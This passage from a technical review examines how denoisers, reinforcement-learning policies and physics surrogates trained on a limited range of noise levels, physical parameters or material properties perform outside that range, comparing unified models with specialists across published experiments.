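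Rescaling changes nothing for a network without additive constants, because f(y) and 4f(y/4) are identical. A specialist with constants needs explicit rescaling, and the user has to know or estimate σ to choose the factor. In both cases, any errors left after denoising y/4 are multiplied by 4.

Rescaling in the other direction looks less safe. To use a specialist for σ = 50 on an image with σ = 5, the user would multiply the pixel values by 10. Brightness could then reach 2,550, far above anything in the specialist's training data.

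A known symmetry can thus help either design. If a unified model beats the nearest specialist at a new σ, its lead may come entirely from a symmetry that the specialist could also have used. The nearest specialist with rescaling is therefore the fairer baseline.

### Tests at three or four times the training noise

DRUNet has no additive constants, but it takes a noise map as input along with the image. The scaling property therefore applies to the image and the map together: f(αy, ασ) = αf(y, σ). The weights on the map still let the network add an offset to each sum, but this offset grows in proportion to σ.

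Zhang and colleagues trained DRUNet, which has no biases, and a version with biases on noise levels (σ) from 0 to 50. On one image at σ = 200, DRUNet scored 23.55 dB, the version with biases 18.46 dB and FFDNet 20.97 dB. Removing the biases therefore cut the squared error on that image by about two thirds. At σ = 15, 25 and 50, the two versions of DRUNet differed by only 0.01 dB on a standard set of 12 images, so testing within the training range would not have revealed the problem with biases.

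One image is weak evidence for the size of the effect. The biased version also started training with random biases between −1 and 1, a wider range than usual, which may have made its failure worse. But the direction of the effect matches what Mohan and colleagues found across four architectures and many images.

Markou's network, a more recent example, is blind, has only 0.82 million weights, and was trained on σ up to about 64. Its score on 100 image patches fell without a sudden drop, from 28.9 dB at σ = 65 to 22.8 dB at 150 and 20.0 dB at 200. The noisy images at σ = 200 scored 7.4 dB, so the network improved them by 12.6 dB.

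Markou identifies the right control, the same network with biases and a standard normalisation, but did not train it. The paper reports a single trained network and no ablations (tests that remove one component at a time). Its results show that a small blind denoiser can remain useful at three times its training noise, but not how much of that is due to the missing biases.

Markou also clipped the noisy images in training and testing, setting every pixel below 0 to 0 and every pixel above 255 to 255, which is why the noisy images scored 7.4 dB rather than 2.1 dB. At σ = 200, more than half of all pixels hit one of the two limits, while a mid-grey pixel at σ = 64 does so only about 5 per cent of the time. A heavily clipped image is not a scaled copy of a lightly clipped one, so the scaling property does not apply to this test.

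Clipping may be why the score fell by 8.9 dB between σ = 65 and 200, rather than the 4.9 dB expected if error grew in proportion to σ. It also makes the scores hard to compare with those in other papers. On one set of colour photographs at σ = 50, clipping raised the score of Markou's network by 2.23 dB.

### Letting the thresholds grow with the noise

Removing the constants is one remedy, and making them grow with σ is another. Janjušević and colleagues took the second route with CDLNet, a conditioned network whose layers imitate the steps of an older denoising algorithm. Each layer applies a soft threshold τ, which sets values between −τ and τ to 0 and moves all others towards 0 by τ. The thresholds depend on the noise level:

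τ = τ₀ + τ₁σ,

where the network learns τ₀ and τ₁ separately for each layer and filter. The form comes from classical theory, in which a good threshold is proportional to σ. If τ₀ were 0, multiplying the image and σ by the same factor would multiply the output by that factor, as in DRUNet.

For comparison, the team trained a specialist version of CDLNet at each σ and a blind version with fixed thresholds. The table shows PSNR in dB on the 68 test photographs for unified models trained on two narrow ranges. The first row is calculated from the PSNR formula.

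| Model | Trained on 1–20, tested at 50 | Trained on 20–30, tested at 50 | Trained on 20–30, tested at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy image, untouched | 14.15 | 14.15 | 34.15 |
| CDLNet specialist for the test σ | 26.35 | 26.35 | 37.95 |
| CDLNet, thresholds grow with σ | 26.09 | 26.22 | 36.74 |
| CDLNet, fixed thresholds (blind) | 16.09 | 17.74 | 31.14 |
| DnCNN (blind) | 16.76 | 18.30 | 31.73 |
| FFDNet (conditioned) | 24.57 | 23.73 | 33.23 |

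CDLNet was trained only on noise up to σ = 20, yet at σ = 50 it comes within 0.3 dB of a specialist trained at that level. Its recovered gain in decibels is 0.97, with the fixed-threshold version as baseline. The two versions share the rest of their architecture, so the thresholds account for nearly all of the difference between them. On colour photographs the gap to the specialist is larger, at 0.65 dB.

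FFDNet also received the correct σ, but was 1.8 dB behind the specialist in the same test. It did much better than the blind networks, so knowing the noise level helped, but its design doesn't specify how the computation should change at a σ absent from training. The scale-and-shift networks in the particle search had a similar advantage over those with the mass appended to the inputs. CDLNet goes further by taking the form of the dependence on σ from theory, which is probably why its performance holds so far outside the training range.

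Extrapolation to weaker noise can also fail, as the last column shows. At σ = 5, DnCNN, FFDNet and the fixed-threshold CDLNet all scored below the untouched image, so they erased more detail than noise. The adaptive CDLNet improved the image but scored 1.2 dB below the specialist, a recovered gain of 0.82. Janjušević and colleagues suggest that thresholds may need a different formula when the signal is much stronger than the noise.

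CDLNet received the true σ in these tests, but a user would have to estimate it. Using an estimate lowers the score only slightly when the noise is strong. A version trained on σ up to 55 and tested at 75 scored 24.80 dB with the true value and 24.76 dB with an estimate from small patches of the image. A faster estimator lowered the score by 0.57 dB at σ = 5, where errors in σ matter more.

In the same test at σ = 75, DnCNN without constants scored 24.63 dB, so the two remedies were nearly equal. In *WINNet*, Huang and Dragotti (2021) prefer adaptive thresholds because, they argue, removing all constants restricts what a network can express. In their comparison at three noise levels on two sets of test images, DnCNN without constants scored 0.10 to 0.16 dB below the ordinary DnCNN specialists. That loss is small for a network that has to work at unknown noise levels, and DRUNet had no measurable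 loss.

Neither remedy necessarily works for other parameters. Mohan and colleagues also trained networks to remove blur and noise together. In preliminary tests with the blur held fixed, networks without additive constants handled unseen noise levels and ordinary networks did not. At unseen blur levels, however, the networks without additive constants did no better than ordinary ones. Multiplying an image by a number changes the strength of its noise but not the width of its blur, so the symmetry does not connect one blur level to another.

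## Controlling simulated robots under unseen physics

A denoiser produces its output in one step, but a robot chooses many actions in a row, and each one affects the situation it faces next. In reinforcement learning, a policy chooses the actions. After each action, the environment, usually a simulator, returns a new state and a reward. Training adjusts the policy's weights to raise the total reward over an episode, which is one attempt at the task.

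A Markov decision process describes one such problem. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule T that gives the probabilities of the next state, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A contextual Markov decision process adds a context c, such as a mass or a friction coefficient. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, define it through a function that turns each context into an ordinary process:

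M(c) = (S, A, T_c, R_c, γ).

Every context has the same states and actions, but the transitions and rewards can differ. The context is fixed within an episode and may change between episodes. The context is the task parameter of this family, so a specialist is a policy π(s) and a conditioned model is a policy π(s, c).

### A policy that takes the physics as an input

In *Preparing for the Unknown*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017) trained a conditioned policy π(x, μ), which they called a universal policy. Here x is the robot's state and μ is the set of unknown physical quantities. Before each simulated episode, they drew μ at random from a range and gave the true value to both the simulator and the policy.

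They had first tried to build such a policy by training specialists at several values of μ and fitting a regression model across them. This generalised poorly because a small change in μ sometimes required a drastically different policy. Training the specialists separately may add to the problem. Suppose one specialist learns to swing a pole up from the left and its neighbour learns to do it from the right. Both succeed, but the average of their actions may leave the pole hanging. Averaging doesn't carry this risk when the output is a single number that changes smoothly. Researchers have since found other ways to combine specialists with a generalist, for example on video-game levels.

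A real robot seldom has access to its true μ, so Yu and colleagues trained a second network to estimate it from the current state and the last three states and actions. The combination worked badly at first because the estimator had trained only on motion produced by a policy that was given the true μ. When the estimator made an error, the policy acted on the wrong value and produced unfamiliar motion, which led to further errors. Yu and colleagues then ran the policy on the estimated values, recorded the true μ alongside the resulting motion, and retrained the estimator on this data. After three to five rounds, the policy did nearly as well with estimated values as with true ones.

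They tested the system on four simulated tasks:

- balancing two linked poles on a cart, with the lower pole's centre of mass shifted sideways by up to 0.6 m in either direction
- throwing a block of unknown mass to a height of 2 m
- hopping forward on one leg, with floor friction between 0.3 and 1.0
- swinging up a pole of 0.2 to 0.8 m with an extra mass of 0.1 to 1.0 kg at its tip.

On the balancing task, the universal policy did better than a blind policy trained over the same range. Yu and colleagues also say that it performed comparably to specialists, but they report no specialist results. Those results would matter most for the hopper, which did well only at friction values from 0.6 to 1.0. A specialist trained at 0.4 would have shown whether the floor is too slippery for hopping at that value or whether sharing one policy across the range caused the failure.

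In another hopper test, friction changed mid-episode, which never happened in training. The floor's friction was 0.9 except between 20 and 30 m, where it differed. The estimator detected the change, and the hopper did better than one whose policy kept receiving 0.9 as the friction value.

To test the policy beyond its training range, Yu and colleagues lengthened the pole from 0.8 to 1.4 m while raising the mass from 1.0 to 1.9 kg. Surprisingly, the policy did much better with estimated values than with the true ones. They suggest that the estimator learned to switch between behaviours the policy already had. A related possibility is that the estimator kept its estimates in or near the training range because it had trained only on values inside it. The policy would then have treated a 1.2 m pole as one of about 0.8 m, much as someone with a set of specialists would use the nearest one. The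 true value was an input the policy had never received in training.

### The 2018 benchmark

Early papers on this problem each used their own tasks and parameter ranges. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) proposed a common test with six tasks, from balancing a pole to making a two-legged robot run. Each task has three versions. The fixed version uses default physics, the random version draws every parameter from a range around its default, and the extreme version draws every parameter from just outside that range. For the running robot, motor power is 0.9 in the fixed version, between 0.7 and 1.1 in the random version, and 0.5 to 0.7 or 1.1 to 1.3 in the extreme version.

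They compared two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, with two methods designed to improve generalisation. EPOpt eventually updates the policy only on the worst 10 per cent of episodes. RL² uses a network with memory, which can infer the physics from past states, actions and rewards. No policy received the parameter values. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over the six tasks. Except for RL², the results are for networks without memory.

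| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Packer and colleagues conclude that the standard algorithms generalised better than the specialised methods. Most of their table supports this, but EPOpt with PPO had the best interpolation score. Its advantage over plain PPO came from the three tasks with continuous actions, and it did worse than PPO on the other three. A2C had the best extrapolation score, but it led EPOpt with PPO by less than the standard deviation of EPOpt with PPO's own score, which was 5.8 points over five runs.

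The default score comes from training and testing on fixed physics, and the interpolation score from training and testing on random physics. The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three success rates: fixed training with random testing, fixed training with extreme testing, and random training with extreme testing. Two of these rates come from a specialist trained at the default value, so the score is a poor measure of how far a unified model extrapolates. A geometric mean is also 0 whenever one of its components is 0. On the pendulum task, PPO never succeeded after training on fixed physics, so its extrapolation score was 0 regardless of how well it coped with extreme physics after training on random physics.

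Extreme physics can also be easier. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, A2C scored 84.1 per cent for interpolation and 89.7 per cent for extrapolation. Packer and colleagues attributed this to the large share of extreme settings in which the car has a strong engine and gets up the hill in a few steps. As with particle masses, distance from the training values predicts difficulty poorly. The team also trained policies on the extreme settings, which would have shown what was attainable there, but did not use them in any of the three scores.

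### Measuring against specialists

The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest because its algorithms date from 2016 and 2017 and each trained for only 15,000 episodes. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) compared a newer algorithm, Dreamer, with specialists. Dreamer learns a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions, and trains its policy on sequences that this model generates.

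The tasks were to balance a pole on a cart and to make a two-legged walker walk. Gravity ranged from 4.9 to 14.7 m/s² in training and from 0.98 to 19.6 m/s² in testing. Pole length ranged from 0.35 to 0.75 in training and from 0.1 to 1.0 in testing. The strength of the walker's motors ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training and from 0.1 to 2.0 in testing. Each unified model trained on 100 values, or pairs of values, drawn from the training range.

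The table shows scores for the pole task with varying pole length, and for the walker with gravity and motor strength both varying. A score of 0 matches random actions and 1 matches a specialist. Each entry is the average of the middle half of the results.

| Model | Pole, images: inside range | Pole, images: outside | Walker, sensors: inside | Walker, sensors: outside | Walker, images: inside | Walker, images: outside |
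|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist at the default value | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Blind | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Conditioned, context added to observations | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Conditioned, context used throughout | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

Inside the training range, all the unified models came within about 5 per cent of the specialists, and blind models did almost as well as conditioned ones. The special

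scores are a demanding reference because each is the best of five training runs, and the specialists always used sensor readings, even when the unified model had only images. The specialist at the default value is a weaker baseline than the nearest specialist would be.

Every model performed worse outside the training range, especially on the pole task with images. The image-based models probably did worse there because they had never seen poles of those lengths, not because the physics was harder. With sensor readings instead of images, even the specialist trained only at the default length scored 0.995 on those poles, so controlling them was easy.

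Images generated by the world models support this explanation. When the context was only part of the observation, the model's images showed an unusually long pole as only as long as the longest one in training. When the model used the context throughout, its images showed the pole a few pixels longer. This is modest evidence of extrapolation, and it is consistent with that model's higher score of 0.37.

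Image inputs were less of a problem when only one parameter lay outside its training range. On the pole task with both gravity and length varying, the model that used the context throughout scored 0.83 with one value outside and 0.33 with both outside. The blind model scored 0.70 and 0.15.

### Whether to tell the policy its context

Conditioning did not consistently help in the table's results. With images, both conditioned models extrapolated better than the blind one, but with sensor readings from the walker and both parameters varying, the blind model extrapolated best. Benjamins and colleagues had already found that direct access to the context did not always help.

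Ndir and colleagues found that knowing the parameter's true value helped enormously in one task and made little difference in another. In their version of the hill-climbing task, engine power in training ran from −5 to 5. A negative value reverses the controls, so the same situation calls for opposite actions. The agent given the true power collected a total reward of about 1.1 million over training, while the blind agent collected about 1,700. In their pole-balancing task, where the time between observations varied, the two agents finished within about 1 per cent of each other, evidently because a single way of balancing suits most of those values.

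It is harder to explain why their four-legged robot did so badly when it received its torso mass, which ranged from 25 to 75 in training. That agent did worse than the blind one during training, so it had trouble learning the task in the first place. Ndir and colleagues don't identify the cause, but it might be poor scaling if the mass entered the network as a raw number, much larger than the joint angles. In that case, the result wouldn't be evidence against supplying the mass.

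Agents can also infer the context from their own motion. One method trains an encoder to turn recent steps into a short code that helps predict the next state, then freezes the encoder and trains a policy that uses the code. Ndir and colleagues instead trained the encoder and policy together, so that the code would capture only what matters for choosing actions. They scaled scores so that 1 is the level of a specialist at the default value. On the four-legged robot, the joint method scored 1.04 for interpolation and 1.06 for extrapolation, compared with 0.93 and 0.95 for the separately trained encoder.

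On the hill-climbing task, the joint method collected about five times as much reward during training as the method with a separately trained encoder. At held-out engine powers, however, the joint method scored only 0.32 and −0.12, while the other scored 0.58 and 0.55. A code fitted closely to one policy may leave out information that matters at new parameter values.

In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), Röder, Benad and colleagues added such an encoder to Dreamer. They tested it on the walker and on a ball-in-cup toy, in which the agent must swing a ball on a string into a cup. String length ran from 0.15 to 0.45 in training and from 0.03 to 0.6 in testing, and the gravity ranges were the same as in the 2024 study. The table gives scores outside the training range. The blind model's scores are calculated from the reported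 percentage gains.

| Model | Ball in cup, sensors | Ball in cup, images | Walker, sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| True context, given to the encoder only | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| True context, used throughout | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Inferred context | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

In all three columns, inferring the context worked better than receiving it. For the walker with images, however, the best model given the true context scored 0.78, and the best model that inferred it scored 0.76. For the ball with images, the 96 per cent gain over the blind model is a rise from 0.14 to 0.27. Both scores are low compared with the 0.92 or more that every model reached inside the range. The bottom row also combines results from two variants of the inferring model, one for each task, because the variant that did best with the ball did slightly worse on the walker.

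Röder and colleagues suggest that policies given the true context overfit to the training values. This agrees with what Yu and colleagues saw with long poles eight years earlier. The ball-in-cup results point to a more specific explanation. When Röder and colleagues changed the most influential number in the inferred code, the world model imagined a ball on a shorter string under stronger gravity. Both changes make the ball swing faster. For small swings, the period is

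2π√(L/g),

where L is the string length and g is gravity, so the motion mainly reveals the ratio L/g. At L = 0.6 and g = 19.6, both values lie far outside the training range, but their ratio is almost the same as at the defaults of 0.3 and 9.81. Swings take about 1.1 seconds in both cases. An agent that infers the context from motion could therefore find this case partly familiar, while one that receives the two numbers gets two inputs it has never seen. The match is incomplete, because the longer string also needs more room. Röder and colleagues did not test this explanation.

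They also prove that a short window of motion can identify the context almost completely, provided that the influence of the system's past states fades quickly and the agent explores enough. The theorem concerns only the information in the code, and doesn't guarantee that the policy will use it well at values outside the training range.

### Working from the equations at one training value

Engineers often know the equations of motion and are unsure only of the parameter values. Chapman and colleagues use the equations to train a policy for nearby contexts while running simulations at only one context, c₀.

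Their method starts from the Bellman equation. Let Q(s, a, c) be the expected total discounted reward after taking action a in state s under context c and following the policy from then on. The equation says that this total is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next:

Q(s, a, c) = E[R(s, a, s′, c) + γ Q(s′, a′, c)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ the next action. Training needs s′ and R at every context of interest, but the simulator provides them only at c₀. The context-enhanced Bellman equation replaces both with straight-line approximations around c₀. When the next state follows from a known function f(s, a, c) without randomness, they are

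s′ at c ≈ f(s, a, c₀) + ∂f/∂c · (c − c₀)

R at c ≈ R + ∂R/∂c · (c − c₀) + ∂R/∂s′ · ∂f/∂c · (c − c₀),

with R and all derivatives taken at c₀. The last term in the second line is there because a different context also leads to a different next state, which changes the reward.

If a push gives a 1 kg cart a speed of 1 m/s, the same push gives a cart of m kg a speed of 1/m m/s. The straight-line approximation around 1 kg is 2 − m. At 1.1 kg it predicts 0.9 m/s instead of 0.909, an error of 0.009. At 1.2 kg the error is 0.033, nearly four times as large for twice the distance from 1 kg. The approximation predicts that a 2 kg cart will not move and that a 3 kg cart will roll backwards.

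Chapman and colleagues prove that the error in Q grows in the same way. For a fixed policy and deterministic transitions, it is at most

(‖c − c₀‖² / (1 − γ)) × [‖D²R‖ + γ(1 + L)‖D²T‖(‖R‖ + ‖DR‖) / (1 − γ max(1, ‖DT‖(1 + L)))].

Here D and D² are first and second derivatives, double bars around a function denote its largest size, and L measures how sharply the policy's actions can change with the state. The second derivatives of the rewards and dynamics measure how far each is from linear, and the error disappears if both derivatives are 0.

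The bound holds only if γ is less than 1/[(‖DT‖ + ‖D²T‖‖c − c₀‖)(1 + L)]. With the common choice γ = 0.99, ‖DT‖(1 + L) has to stay below about 1.01, which means that small differences between states can hardly grow from one step to the next. A pole balanced upright violates this condition because a slight tilt grows quickly. For such tasks the theorem gives no guarantee, and the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

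The bound's main prediction is easy to check in a small grid world, and there the error grew with the square of the distance, as predicted. For robots, Chapman and colleagues used the equation to generate training data. Each recorded step at c₀ yields extra steps for nearby contexts, with the next state and reward adjusted by the formulas above. They compared this method with a baseline trained only at c₀ and with domain randomisation, which here means training in exact simulations of nearby contexts. All three policies received c as an input, but the baseline could not learn its effect because c never varied during its training.

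On a pendulum with varying gravity and target position, the new method and domain randomisation consistently beat the baseline, and the new method did much better than domain randomisation for some distant targets. On a simulated cheetah that had to run at a given speed, the new method and domain randomisation performed about equally at most speeds. Both stayed close to their performance at the training speed for target speeds between 0 and 2, but the baseline did best above 2.6. On a four-legged robot that had to run in a given direction, the new method did about as well as domain randomisation except in one part of the range, where it did worse.

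Matching domain randomisation without simulating any other context is a strong result, but the cheetah and the four-legged robot are weak tests of unseen physics because only their goals changed. The pendulum experiments varied gravity, mass and length. Chapman and colleagues trained no specialists at the test contexts, so their results don't show how far either method fell short of a specialist's performance. The data-generating method also needs deterministic transitions and the derivatives of the dynamics and reward. A simulator with differentiable equations can supply these derivatives, but a robot with unknown dynamics can't supply them directly.

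## Predicting strain and flow for unseen material and fluid properties

In the robot experiments, a simulator computed the physics and a network chose the actions. A surrogate model is a network that replaces the simulator. Engineers run a slow simulation many times, train the network on the results and use it for new cases. Here the task parameters are properties of the material or fluid, such as the share of stone in concrete or the viscosity of a liquid.

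In *No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions*, Winkler and Stoll (2026) trained surrogates that ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than their solver. But the training simulations took so long that, for one of their two flows, the surrogate saved time overall only after about 646 predictions. A surrogate that also works at property values nobody has simulated would spread that simulation time over more predictions.

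### Concrete with more or less stone

Fourel and colleagues built a surrogate model that predicts strain, the local stretching and shearing inside a loaded block of concrete. Its input is a three-dimensional map of which small cubes (voxels) are stone and which are cement. For each voxel, it outputs the six components of strain under each of six basic loads, 36 numbers in total. The simulated concrete is linearly elastic, so an engineer can combine these numbers to find the strain under any load.

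The team simulated four microstructures. Stone made up 20 or 40 per cent of the volume, and the stones were either about equally wide in all directions or 1.5 times as long as they were wide. Each specialist trained on 192 samples of one microstructure, and a generalist trained on all four. Errors are percentages of the strain applied to the whole block. The specialists transferred much better from 40 per cent stone to 20 per cent than the other way round.

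The likely reason is that dense concrete contains most of the stone arrangements found in sparse concrete, but not the other way round. The largest errors occur where stone meets cement. Concrete with 40 per cent stone has more of these boundaries and more narrow gaps between stones, where one stone affects the strain around the next. The training data for a 20 per cent specialist contains few of these gaps, but a random sample at 40 per cent also has places where a stone lies some way from its neighbours.

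Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the asymmetry. The error is an average over all voxels, so any network tends to have a lower error on a block with fewer boundaries. Training also stopped at 1 per cent error. The specialist for 20 per cent stone and rounder stones reached this in 3,264 steps, fewer than any other model, so it had the least training when it was tested on the harder material. Training every specialist for the same number of steps would show how much the difference in training mattered.

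On this evidence, an engineer who can train on only one value should choose 40 per cent. But the hardest value is not always the best choice. In the particle search, a network trained only at 500 GeV, the hardest mass, generalised worst. Dense concrete includes sparse patches, but collisions at 500 GeV do not include the clearer signals of heavier particles.

The generalist trained on all four microstructures, so its low errors show only the benefit of covering them all in training. To support a claim about held-out values, a generalist would have to be trained on three microstructures and tested on the fourth, with each left out in turn. Even that would test only a new combination of familiar properties, because the missing microstructure would share its stone content with one training set and its stone shape with another. Concrete with 30 per cent stone would test interpolation, and concrete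 with 50 per cent would test extrapolation.

Fourel and colleagues also looked for a way to recognise unfamiliar concrete without running the solver. They used maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two sets of data, to compare the network's internal features on new samples with those on its training samples. Within each specialist, this distance rose with the error, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99, though each correlation rests on only four microstructures. The correlation was weakest for the specialists trained at 40 per cent, and the team say the measure does not fully explain why those specialists transfer so well. A large distance is a useful warning that a microstructure is new, but the network may still predict it accurately.

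### Emulators that receive a coefficient

A partial differential equation describes how quantities such as velocity change across space and time. Surrogates for flows are often emulators that learn to predict the state a short time later from the current state, and repeating this with each output as the next input produces a whole trajectory. The basic emulator in *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026) works for one equation with one set of coefficients, so it is a specialist.

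Shokar, Kerswell and Haynes (2025), in *Conditioning on PDE Parameters to Generalise Deep Learning Emulation*, trained a conditioned emulator in two stages to reduce the data needed. They first trained it at a single parameter value, then continued training at a lower learning rate (fine-tuning) on smaller datasets from several other values. The parameter sets scales and shifts inside the network, much like the scale-and-shift layers in the particle search. In the first stage the scales stay at 1 and the shifts at 0, so the network learns the general dynamics before it learns how they vary with the parameter.

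One test used the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaos:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x + ∂²u/∂x² + ∂⁴u/∂x⁴ = 0.

The parameter is the length L of the domain. The emulator trained on 5,000 snapshots at L = 22 and then on 500 at each of 36, 48, 64, 98, 128 and 200. At the held-out lengths 56 and 144, it followed the true solution for about seven Lyapunov times, as it did at L = 22. (A Lyapunov time is the time a tiny error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.)

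Generalising to a new length L is easier than it looks, because the local rule the network has to learn is almost the same at every length. L does not appear in the equation, the grid spacing stays close to 0.4, and each layer combines only nearby points. A blind emulator might have done as well, but Shokar and colleagues don't report one.

Their other test is better because its parameter, β, changes the equation itself. The equation describes bands of wind, or jets, on a rotating planet, and β sets how quickly the effect of the rotation changes with latitude. The team trained the emulator at nine values of β from 0.3 to 2.7 and tested it at 0.45, 0.75, 1.65 and 2.55, each halfway between two training values. Random forcing makes individual trajectories unpredictable, so they compared the emulator's statistics with those of simulations. The two agreed well, though less well as β rose. At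 β = 1.35, also held out, the emulator reproduced the spread of waiting times until two jets merged.

The comparison included no specialist or nearest-value emulator. Each held-out β was only 0.15 from a training value, so it is unclear how much the conditioning contributed. Shokar and colleagues claim only interpolation for these results.

### Adapting from one trajectory

Sometimes nobody knows the new coefficient, but someone has recorded one example of the system's behaviour. Kassaï Koupaï, Mifsut Benet and colleagues (2024), in *GEPS*, use that example to adjust a small part of a trained network. For each layer, the weights in a system e are

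Wᵉ = W + A diag(cᵉ) B.

All systems share the matrices W, A and B. Each system also has its own short list of numbers, cᵉ, which is the same in every layer and which diag places on the diagonal of a matrix. Training fits the matrices and the lists together. For a new system, the method freezes the matrices, starts c at its average over the training systems and adjusts it until the network reproduces the one trajectory. The new system is not held out in the strict sense used here, because the model receives some data from it.

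The table shows relative errors in per cent for new trajectories of the training systems and of the new systems.

| System | What changed at test time | Training systems | New systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Damping and driving force together | 20.8 | 50.8 |
| Gray–Scott chemical reaction | Both reaction settings outside their training ranges | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Burgers equation | Viscosity outside its training range, new force | 0.26 | 5.3 |
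| Kolmogorov flow | New force and larger domain, viscosity inside its range | 29.4 | 51.0 |

The four tests that the paper calls out-of-distribution differ in kind. The pendulum test largely combines effects seen separately in training, where each pendulum had either damping or a driving force. Some test pendulums also had new natural frequencies, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the combination. The chemical reaction test is the only clean extrapolation in numerical parameters. Its result is encouraging, although the reported uncertainty (2.1 points) is larger than the error.

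For the Kolmogorov flow, a two-dimensional flow driven by an imposed force, raising the number of example trajectories from 1 to 16 lowered the error only from 52.2 to 52.0 per cent when the method adjusted just the short list c. When it could also adjust A and B, the error fell from 45 to 36.4 per cent. Evidently, c alone could not represent what was different about the new flow.

Kassaï Koupaï and colleagues also trained a separate network for each training system, and on two of the equations GEPS matched or beat the average of these specialists. They trained none for the new systems, so GEPS can't be compared with specialists there.

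Another approach puts the examples in the model's input without changing its weights. *In-Context Learning for Multi-Fidelity Multiscale Model Closure and Cross-Operator Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reports an error of 3.66 per cent for new equations whose coefficient lay within the training range of 0.5 to 2, and only moderately higher errors outside it. Replacing the detailed solutions in the examples with those of a different equation raised the error to 11.28 per cent, so the model was using the examples, and its success outside the range depended on having solutions to the right equation.

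### Errors inside and outside the range

For flows, the usual task parameter is the Reynolds number,

Re = UL/ν,

where U is a typical speed, L a typical length and ν the viscosity. A higher Reynolds number means that viscosity damps the motion less, so finer eddies survive.

Shi (2026), in *Striding Across Reynolds Numbers*, trained networks at a Reynolds number of 1,000 and tested them at 10,000. After 10 passes through the data, a U-Net, which combines coarse and fine views of the flow, had an error of 3.3 per cent at the training value and 33.9 per cent at the new one. After 50 passes, the error had fallen to 1.5 per cent at the training value but was still 33.9 per cent at the new one.

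A Fourier neural operator, a popular design that represents the flow as a sum of waves, had an average error of 46.7 per cent at the new value. Finding the most similar stored state at Re = 1,000 and copying what came next gave 41.0 per cent. A more refined lookup method gave 38.3 per cent, and much of that error came from drift, because each wrong prediction led to a worse match at the next step. Matching on the true state each time cut the error to 26.5 per cent. These models are all specialists, so the experiment provides little evidence about conditioning. Shi also trained no models at Re = 10,000, so it is unclear how low the error could have been.

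A model can still work slightly outside its training range. *Neural-POD* (2026) trained on viscosities from 0.005 to 0.01 and still produced the right basic flow patterns at 0.004. Accuracy can also drop inside the range. In *Sparse-Supervised Hybrid Parameterized Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Incompressible Flows Across Reynolds Numbers* (2026), a network trained on Re from 50 to 300 lost accuracy above about 200, and was even less accurate at 10, at 30, and at 400 and above.

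The direction of a step outside the training range can matter as much as its size, as it did for concrete. *Physics-Guided Generative Surrogates for Parametric Rarefied Flows with Neural-Field Auto-Decoders* (2026) studies thin gases, whose task parameter is the Knudsen number, the average distance a molecule travels between collisions divided by the size of the container. One model's error was about 40 times as large in a test below the training range as in a test above it. The flow above the range kept the broad patterns seen in training, while below it the layers of gas along the walls became thinner and the changes across them sharper.

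### When the flow changes regime

Winkler and Stoll's two flows show why only some extrapolation is easy. One is a thin film of liquid between a rotating pad and a wafer. It obeys the linear Stokes equations, so doubling the speeds of the moving surfaces doubles the liquid's velocity everywhere. The same kind of symmetry let a denoiser handle stronger noise by rescaling the image.

The other case is the wake behind a cylinder, which settles into a steady flow below a Reynolds number of about 47. Above that number, vortices break away from alternate sides of the cylinder and the flow oscillates indefinitely, so rescaling a steady wake cannot produce an oscillating one.

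A simplified equation for the strength A of the oscillation shows the difficulty:

dA/dt = 0.1(Re − 47)A − A³.

The factor 0.1 is only illustrative. Below Re = 47, any oscillation dies out and A settles at 0. Above 47, A settles at √(0.1(Re − 47)), which is 1 at Re = 57. If all the training data are settled flows below 47, A is 0 in every example. As in the opening section, where two truths agreed on all the training data, these examples fit both a wake that starts to oscillate at a higher Re and one that never does.

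Training values on both sides of the threshold help, but interpolation is still inaccurate near it. A straight line between A = 0 at Re = 37 and A = 1 at Re = 57 predicts A = 0.5 at Re = 47, where the true value is 0. For a smooth curve, spacing the training values four times as closely cuts the largest error of straight-line interpolation to about a sixteenth. Just above the threshold, where the curve is a square root, the same change only halves the error. *Supervised machine learning of compressible flow past a rotating cylinder* (2026) describes a similar difficulty near a threshold at Re ≈ 5650, where small changes in Re greatly alter the drag.

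Data from before a flow settles can be more informative. When A is small, the A³ term is negligible and the oscillation grows or shrinks at the rate 0.1(Re − 47). That rate is −2 at Re = 27 and −1 at Re = 37. A straight line through these two values reaches 0 at 47 and +1 at 57, so it predicts the onset correctly using only data from below it. An emulator therefore has a chance of predicting the new regime if it learns how disturbances fade, but not if it learns only settled flows. The onset of turbulence is even harder to predict because many interacting motions appear and no single amplitude describes them.

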